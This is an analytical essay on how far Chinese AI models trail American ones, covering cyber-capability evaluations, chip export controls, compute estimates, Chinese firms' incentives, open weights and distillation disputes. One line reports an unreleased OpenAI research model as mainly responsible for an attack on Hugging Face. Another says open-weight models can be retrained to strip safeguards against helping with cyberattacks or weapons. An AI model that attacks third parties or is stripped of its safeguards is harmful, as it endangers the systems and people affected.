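In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a smaller gap on cyberattacks alone. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old American model that was not at the frontier even when it was new. Overall, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six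 to ten through most of 2025.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 that same month. It did very well on general tests but poorly when American and British government testers measured its ability to exploit software flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The test had only 41 tasks, and CAISI's estimate of K3's cyber ability had a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models, which had taken more tests.

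Later figures are close to the long-run average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the US lead at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap.

### What could make the estimates wrong

Developers choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI measured a lag of eight months. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek may have picked flattering tests, or it may have trained the model on material that resembled well-known public questions. Either would explain why the model did so much worse on the two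 tests that were not public. Estimates of the American lead that rely on developers' own figures are therefore likely to be too low.

Public rankings also understate the American lead because they omit unreleased models. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. The two months are one writer's estimate, but such models do exist. OpenAI never released the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and no public ranking includes it.

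Distillation can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model trained on an American model's answers may come close to matching it on problems like those in the training data but fall further behind on unfamiliar ones.

Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack with 99% reliability, and a failed step ends the attempt, it finishes about 72% of the time. At 95% reliability, it finishes only 19% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two models would look almost equal. This may be why AISI found a larger gap on its simulated network than on short tasks. However, AISI tested fewer networks and could not tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

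Some biases exaggerate the lead instead. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Cyber tests can also exaggerate the lead, since a company that has put little work into teaching its model to exploit software may be much closer on everything else. CAISI also has an institutional interest, because its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI published its scores test by test, and Britain's AISI also found Chinese models behind.

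These biases probably make the true lead somewhat larger than public scores suggest. Hidden models and selective reporting can each shift the estimate by months, but AISI called its own underestimate slight.

### Is China catching up or falling behind?

People who say China is catching up mostly cite percentages and rankings. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, calculated that Chinese models were 6% behind American ones in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap was about 3% by October, the lowest on record.

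These percentages are differences in test scores, which shrink as models approach the maximum. Suppose that one model's odds of solving any task are always 14 times another's, as CAISI found for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the weaker model scores 50% on a test, the stronger one scores 93%, a gap of 43 points. On an easier test where the weaker model scores 97%, the stronger one scores 99.8%, so the gap is less than 3 points even though neither model has changed. A record-low percentage may therefore mean that the tests have become too easy.

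Kimi K3 prompted the boldest claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, and ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, in the broader text ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six- to eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Votes show which answers users like, but few voters can check whether a long program is secure or a proof is correct.

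Moonshot's own published results were less one-sided. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). If those results were representative, K3 would have been roughly level with OpenAI's best released model and behind Anthropic's. However, they came from the developer, and K3's weak result on software exploits suggests they were not representative.

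Paid work provides better evidence of Chinese progress. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Chinese models could become this useful even if the American lead stayed the same, because they would only need to reach the level of the American models of early 2026, which were already good enough to sell.

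Ahmed argued the opposite, warning that the lag could grow to nine months as American restrictions took effect. He compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. The nine months is a forecast, and an 18-point gap can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores rise. Epoch found that models trained to reason step by step have raised the top score by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. A six-month lead equals 7 points at the first rate and 3 at the second, so China could fall further behind in capability even if the lag stayed at six months.

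The lead has changed little when measured in months. Epoch's average was seven months up to the end of 2025, CAISI measured eight in spring 2026, and Epoch's November figure was six to seven. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in a single estimate. The British cyber results are the best evidence that the gap is narrowing, but AISI warned that they did not show whether Chinese models would match the large jumps that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kimi K3's result on software exploits suggests that Chinese models had not matched those jumps three months later.

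The lead also belongs to very few companies. In July, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models ranked above Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. The Taiwanese news article *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6* (聯合新聞網) reported that K3 also outscored the models of Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a ranking by the Japanese publisher Nikkei and the American company Weights & Biases. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, other American companies might not keep the country ahead. China has more companies close to its own frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, so the failure of any one Chinese developer would matter less.

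### Leads that model tests miss

A country gains little from a model that its companies and army do not use. American companies lead in users and revenue. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Chinese models are often much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For routine work, a customer may reasonably prefer a cheap model that is seven months behind.

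China is far ahead in manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total and over eight times the American number. Those machines mostly repeat programmed movements, so the count is weak evidence of who will build robots that can reason, but it does show that China has the factories and engineers to apply better AI to physical work quickly. Military adoption is harder to compare because both armed forces keep much of it secret. Adoption also depends on procurement, training and data from the field, and an older model that soldiers trust may be more useful than a new one they have never used.

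These other strengths are an argument against slowing down. If America's main advantage is its models and China is better at applying AI, a slowdown would give up the only lead the United States has. The AI governance researcher Zilan Qian rejected much of this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that it lacks. Its supply of engineers has not drained American laboratories either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

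Qian's reply is convincing on whether China could overtake the American frontier during a short slowdown, but less convincing on how much the American lead matters. Chinese factories could still use every available model during a pause on training, and the United States might lose economic or military ground even if it kept its lead in models. That lead is still the right measure for an agreement meant to prevent loss of control, because such an agreement would restrict the most capable systems.

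### How long could the United States slow alone?

The measurements support a lead of four to nine months for released American models over released Chinese ones, most likely six to eight. Counting unreleased American models might add two months, raising the top of the range to about eleven. Estimates of a few weeks depend on tests that poorly predict how models perform on difficult work.

The United States could therefore delay its progress by four to eleven months in total if Chinese companies kept up their pace. For it to gain Amodei's extra year, Chinese companies would have to lose one to eight months of progress.

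A cautious government would not use up its whole estimated lead. If the United States believed it was seven months ahead and delayed development by seven months, but its true lead was four, China would end up three months ahead. The evidence supports a US delay of at most about three or four months without help from the Chinese government or Chinese companies.

Giving up even part of the lead is politically difficult. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", which is an argument against giving up any of it. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, none had a clear answer.

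## How much of the US lead rests on access to chips?

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, while Chinese companies own about a tenth. The United States and its allies also control most of what it takes to make more. The difference in chip ownership could account for most of American models' six-to-eight-month lead, and it is the part of the lead that the US government can change by law.

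### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip passes through several countries before it trains anything.

| Link | What happens there | Who controls it | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | United States: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei and about ten smaller designers, with weaker chips |
| Lithography machines | Light prints the circuits on silicon wafers | Netherlands (ASML), with Japan in older types | No access to ASML's best machines |
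| Fabrication | Factories turn wafers into processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC, several years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory feeds data to the processor | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) and the United States (Micron) | CXMT, still building up production |
| Data centres | Operators connect thousands of chips | Mostly American companies | Large operators that are short of advanced chips |
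| Power | Grids supply the electricity | Each country for itself | About twice American generation |

American law applies to most of the chip supply chain, including the parts abroad. A foreign-made product can need an American licence if it was made using American technology or software. This is why TSMC can't make advanced AI chips for Huawei, though neither company is American.

Lithography is the hardest bottleneck for China to remove, because finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength and only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints its finest circuits with 193-nanometre light and has to expose the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors that reduce the number of working chips on each wafer.

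Even so, SMIC can make a lot of processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could produce tens of millions of processors a year. Yet the Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours controls, reports that the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as its American competition.

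Both figures can be right, because a processor without high-bandwidth memory is not a usable AI chip, and China makes little of that memory. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised the rules as an attempt to delay Chinese AI and weaken China's chip industry. Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. Hudson put Nvidia's best at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

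### How much compute does each country have?

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the Chinese supply from every source it could identify:

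| Source of China's compute | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is 14% of the world's compute, or 9% without the rented chips. A second ChinaTalk article worked from the compute needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at 2.8 million. But it assumed that Chinese chips are busy only 20% of the time. At 30%, the answer would have been 1.9 million, so the agreement between the two articles is weaker support than it looks.

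Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of compute at 11%, using Epoch's data on who owns the chips. It measures compute by the electricity the chips draw, which overstates the share of a country with inefficient chips, but Epoch's data leave out smuggled chips, which understates China's share. A fair estimate is that Chinese companies own about a tenth of the compute.

The American share of the world's compute is about three-quarters, according to the White House figure mentioned earlier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of their compute runs search engines, advertising and customers' software. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all of China had, but not eight times as much.

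### Export controls from 2022 to the H200

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips that had the same arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them before BIS tightened the rule in October 2023.

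Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a chip Nvidia sold elsewhere, but plenty of memory. Training depends mostly on arithmetic, whereas running a finished model depends more on memory, so the H20 was good for serving users but poor for building models. China bought about 1.5 million. Washington began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports.

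The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended licensing requirements for chip exports to most of the world and added a control on the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began to judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Exporters could send China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers, and they had to check their buyers and submit the chips to independent testing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the United States also raised tariffs on chips of the same performance.

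Few H200s seem to have reached China. ChinaTalk left them out of its count because regulators were holding up the orders. Bloomberg reported in September 2026, via NDTV, that Beijing had avoided the H200 in order to develop its own chip industry. American conditions complicated the purchases, but the Chinese government's reluctance probably mattered more, since it had already rejected the H20 after Washington allowed its sale.

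### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the smuggled total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations of missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each seemed to handle. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have found, and Epoch's central guess was about 25%. If they have found 80%, the true total is not much above the known cases, but if they have found 10%, it could be several times larger.

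The two largest cases on the list involve the server maker Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia. American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The company denies sending chips to China.

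Renting chips was simpler and mostly legal. A Chinese company could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on Nvidia's newest chips, send its training data over the internet and download the finished weights. The chips never entered China, and BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60%.

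ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, since chips in training mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and a delay between Beijing and a data center in Malaysia hardly matters. Splitting one run across many small sites would be much harder, and Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may also be an obstacle.

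### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new American rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts, which news reports often treated as one.

One part covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more computing power than a limit set by BIS to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 16,000 and 750 of them reach the limit. About 330 of Nvidia's newer chips would also reach it, according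 to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

For a frontier developer, 750 chips is very little computing power. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year. Customers can't get round the limit by splitting the work between sites, because BIS counts linked sites together. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which helps online shops and social media companies.

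The other part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences, with an exception for approved companies.

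WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the American exemption covers only these country licences, not the limit on serving Chinese customers. Oracle can therefore ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but it needs permission to rent large numbers of them there to ByteDance. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, and Chinese companies can still rent from those, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). American authorities can monitor data centres at home more easily than those abroad, which may explain the difference.

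The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale found it unclear whether BIS can impose the whole rule without that law. The government was also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. It came out four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reported that Nvidia had lobbied against the rule.

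China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry asked for talks but promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Both ministries said the rule broke understandings between Trump and Xi, while Washington says it closes a loophole in existing limits.

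### How many months is a shortage of chips worth?

Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, close to its historical rate, and that a model's ability depends on nothing else. A rival with 1/k of the leader's compute can train today what the leader could train T years ago, where 5ᵀ = k. The lag is therefore

T = ln k / ln 5 years.

With k = 5, the rival is 12 months behind. With k = 10, it is about 17 months behind.

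The hard part is choosing k, the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Comparing the two countries' total compute gives a k of eight or nine and a lag of about 16 months. But individual companies train the models, and Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one gives a lag of just over nine months. Even that is longer than the measured lag of six to eight months, which would fit a k of about 2.2 to 2.9.

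Better algorithms explain part of the difference. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the leader's model from last year was built with methods a third as efficient as today's. A rival with today's methods could therefore match that model with a third of the compute. With compute also growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the lag becomes ln k / ln 15.

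| Leader's advantage in compute (k) | Lag from compute alone | Lag when both have the latest methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3.5 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |

Chinese companies don't get every American method immediately. If they learn of each improvement six months late, the lag grows by a little over two months, whatever the value of k. A Chinese laboratory with 1/3.5 of the compute would then be about eight months behind, with five and a half of those months due to the shortage of chips. This result is close to the measured lead partly by luck, but it suggests that chips could account for about two-thirds of the lead.

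Published research and distillation both help shorten China's lag in methods. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passing off the answers as its own model's. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

A company with few chips can also concentrate them on one training run. Suppose an American laboratory uses a tenth of its chips for its largest run and the rest to serve customers or run experiments. A Chinese laboratory has a fifth as many chips in total but puts a quarter of them into one run. The American advantage in that run is then 2 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and the lag from compute alone falls from twelve months to five. The Chinese laboratory can run fewer experiments and serves its customers more slowly as a result, but tests of its best model don't measure either effect.

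Because the lead depends on the logarithm of compute, any single policy changes it less than one might expect. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast that Chinese companies would rent nearly a third of their advanced compute abroad by the end of 2027. Losing all of that would leave them with two-thirds as much compute and put them two to three months further behind. Selling China a million H200s would have raised its present total from 2.8 million to 3.8 million H100-equivalents and brought it one to two months closer. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the lead, but not compared with the three or four months for which the United States could prudently slow down alone.

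### Why compute may count for more in future

So far people have done most AI research, and China has many good researchers. Compute will matter more if AI systems take over that work, because the number of systems a company can run depends on how many chips it has.

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. This matches a simple formula in which output is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and compute, if both laboratories have the same number of researchers. If the researchers are also AI systems running on the chips, output is proportional to compute itself, and the American laboratory works 3.5 times as fast. The lags in the table above assume that both countries keep improving at the same rate. If one does research three times as fast as the other, the lag grows every month.

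This might not happen if human judgement about which experiments to run remains the bottleneck, or if progress depends on a few ideas that leak or that spies steal. A Chinese company that copies an American discovery needs no compute to rediscover it. Still, the possibility gives Washington a strong reason to hold on to its chips and Beijing a strong reason to want more, because a ratio that now sets China back some months could set it back much further.

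### Do the controls preserve the lead or speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Chinese developers have said for years that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article by a writer who toured several leading Chinese AI companies, also concludes that they are short of chips.

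Chinese developers have reasons to complain of a chip shortage, since it makes their results more impressive and gives Washington's critics an argument. Their spending and their investors' trades are better evidence that chips are scarce. Epoch found that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. When word of the November rule spread, Chinese companies rushed to reserve computing capacity abroad. On the day after the announcement, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%.

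The shortage is therefore real, and the controls cause a good part of it. It is harder to tell whether they are also creating a competitor. SMIC's shares rose as much as 9% on the day the AI developers' shares fell, because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said Beijing's priority is to free itself from American technology within two to three years, and that the new restrictions had made this goal more urgent but had not changed it.

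Nvidia argues that the United States should sell its chips to China. It says Chinese companies that write their software for Nvidia chips will keep buying them, and Huawei will lose the customers who would have paid for its next generation of chips. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is sound. Chipmakers improve by selling large numbers of chips, and a ban on the best foreign chips protects Chinese chipmakers from competition at home.

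The main problem with the argument that US export controls protect Huawei's market is that China limited imports of the H20 and avoided the H200 at times when Washington was willing to sell them. A government that wants self-sufficiency enough to refuse American chips will protect Huawei's market with or without US controls. The refusals are also a problem for supporters of controls, who describe China as desperate for American hardware. That may be true of Chinese companies, but the government has been willing to make them wait.

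Supporters of the controls have a stronger argument about supply than about demand. Controls on chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit what those manufacturers can make. Epoch AI has described Chinese chip supply as spread across too many developers and high in defects, both of which make large training runs harder. Over 90% of the notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Money has not yet solved the problem of lithography either. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but that it had not made a working chip.

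Critics and supporters of the export controls on chips both cite the steady American lead since 2023. Critics say that China has kept up despite the controls, and supporters say that it would have caught up without them. The lead can't settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with five times as many chips.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. In 2026 the controls keep Chinese companies from buying compute that they want and Huawei can't replace. By 2028 or 2029 Chinese factories may have enough memory and good enough machines to replace it, and the controls may speed this up. People who expect the decisive period in AI to come within two years will accept a stronger Huawei afterwards, while those who expect it in the 2030s may think the United States is using up its influence too early. If the first group is right, the lead that chips provide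 will be most useful for slowing down during the next two or three years, and it may shrink if the American government waits longer.

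## Would competing Chinese AI companies slow down?

No Chinese AI company is likely to slow down alone. Chinese developers compete with one another as well as with American ones, and a developer that stops improving its model gives its customers a reason to leave. The central government could probably stop the largest training runs inside China, although it has never limited how capable a model may be. Nobody can withdraw the models these companies have already published.

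### What each company gains from a better model

| Company | Where its money comes from | What a better model brings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early models | Scientific and national standing more than profit |
| Moonshot | Venture investors, including Alibaba | Subscriptions and paid access to its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Cloud customers who run its Qwen models |
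| Z.ai (Zhipu in China) | Share sales in Hong Kong and city investment funds | Paid access to its GLM models, now most of its revenue |
| ByteDance | Advertising on its video apps | Users for its chatbot, Doubao, and cloud customers |
| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances and cars | An assistant of its own for those devices |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones and chips | Demand for its Ascend AI chips |

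Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it has to publish accounts, and they show how hard it would be for a start-up to stop. Its revenue grew by 400% in the first half of the year, to 953.9 million yuan (about $142 million), according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). It spent more than twice that on research and development. By the calculation in Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), the extra gross profit covered less than a third of the increase in research spending. Yet August alone brought in nearly as much revenue as the whole first half.

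Research cost Z.ai 2.13 billion yuan in those six months, and its adjusted loss was 1.96 billion. If it had stopped all research and kept every customer, it would have roughly broken even. But customers can switch to a rival's model by changing a few lines of code. If every developer stopped at the same time, customers would have no better model to switch to, and all the companies would save money. This is something like the prisoner's dilemma, and a government that made them all stop could leave them better off. Their shareholders might disagree, because Z.ai's shares still cost ten times their offer price at the end of August, and investors pay that much only if they expect rapid growth.

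A price war adds to the pressure. In May 2024 ByteDance priced its main model, by its own account, 99% below the industry's usual rate, and within a week Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97%. Exame's *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Xiaomi were still cutting prices aggressively. Z.ai instead raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of that year, yet use of its models grew by 400%. A company can raise prices and still gain use only while its model stands out. When Chinese rivals later released a wave of new models, Z.ai's shares fell by 7.7% in a day.

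A freeze would hurt some Chinese AI companies more than others. ByteDance and Alibaba have hundreds of millions of users between them and could manage with today's models for some time. Moonshot and DeepSeek have little to offer except a better model. Huawei would sell fewer chips for training, though it could still supply companies that run finished models.

Z.ai is expanding. Its chairman, Liu Debin, said it had begun work on a model with more parameters, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. The company named its limited compute as a constraint on growth. It also said it had improved GLM-5.3 entirely through later training, without changing the underlying model. A ceiling on pretraining alone would not have covered that improvement.

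### Open weights and the limits of a training ban

Publishing a model's weights makes commercial sense for a company that few people know. Foreign customers who would never send data to a server in China can run the model on their own machines. Users also supply the chips, which helps a developer that has too few. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot suspended new registrations because it ran short of compute, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Z.ai is considering deals in which foreign cloud companies would install its open-weight models and share the revenue. Alibaba and Huawei can give models away and earn money from the computers that run them.

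Companies choose openness for business reasons, and they make exceptions. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. But the government also has a political interest in openness. In 2026 Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. The Daily Jagran (2026) called this an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems.

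Arms control normally depends on states being able to lock up or destroy what they have agreed to give up, which nobody can do with a published model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, for example, take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. They fit on a portable drive and take about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Two ordinary servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each have enough memory to hold the model. Existing copies would keep working even if the United States and China banned all new training.

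Owners of those copies could also keep improving them. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Others can similarly retrain a model to remove its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or weapons. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining, so a FLOP ceiling would not stop it.

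An agreement would therefore need a separate rule on publication that applies before a model is released. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because anyone could see a breach on the day it happened. Beijing already has some of the legal powers it would need for such a rule. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that in October 2026 the commerce ministry said it would add 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list of products that exporters must register. Registration lets officials see what is leaving the country but does not by itself stop it.

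A rule limiting the publication of model weights would also have a drawback for Washington. American and British government testers could measure DeepSeek V4 Pro thoroughly because its weights were public. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the United States would know less about how close they were to American developers.

### The distillation dispute

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks and saves the answers as training material, ideally with the step-by-step reasoning behind them. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the work of the model being trained. American companies routinely do this with their own models. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it forbids competitors to copy Claude's abilities in this way.

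In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another listed Chinese start-up, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It said it had identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month. In April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" copying, and promised to share information with American companies and look for ways to punish those responsible (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*).

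Kratsios then named a model, saying in July that Moonshot had used outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, independently found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that Claude's outputs were in K3's training data, but it does not prove a deliberate campaign, because those outputs are also all over the internet.

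Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the US accusation of IP theft, noting that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quoted experts who called the accusation reckless and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian did not mention that Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3's launch. That is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but long enough to add another model's answers in the last stages of training.

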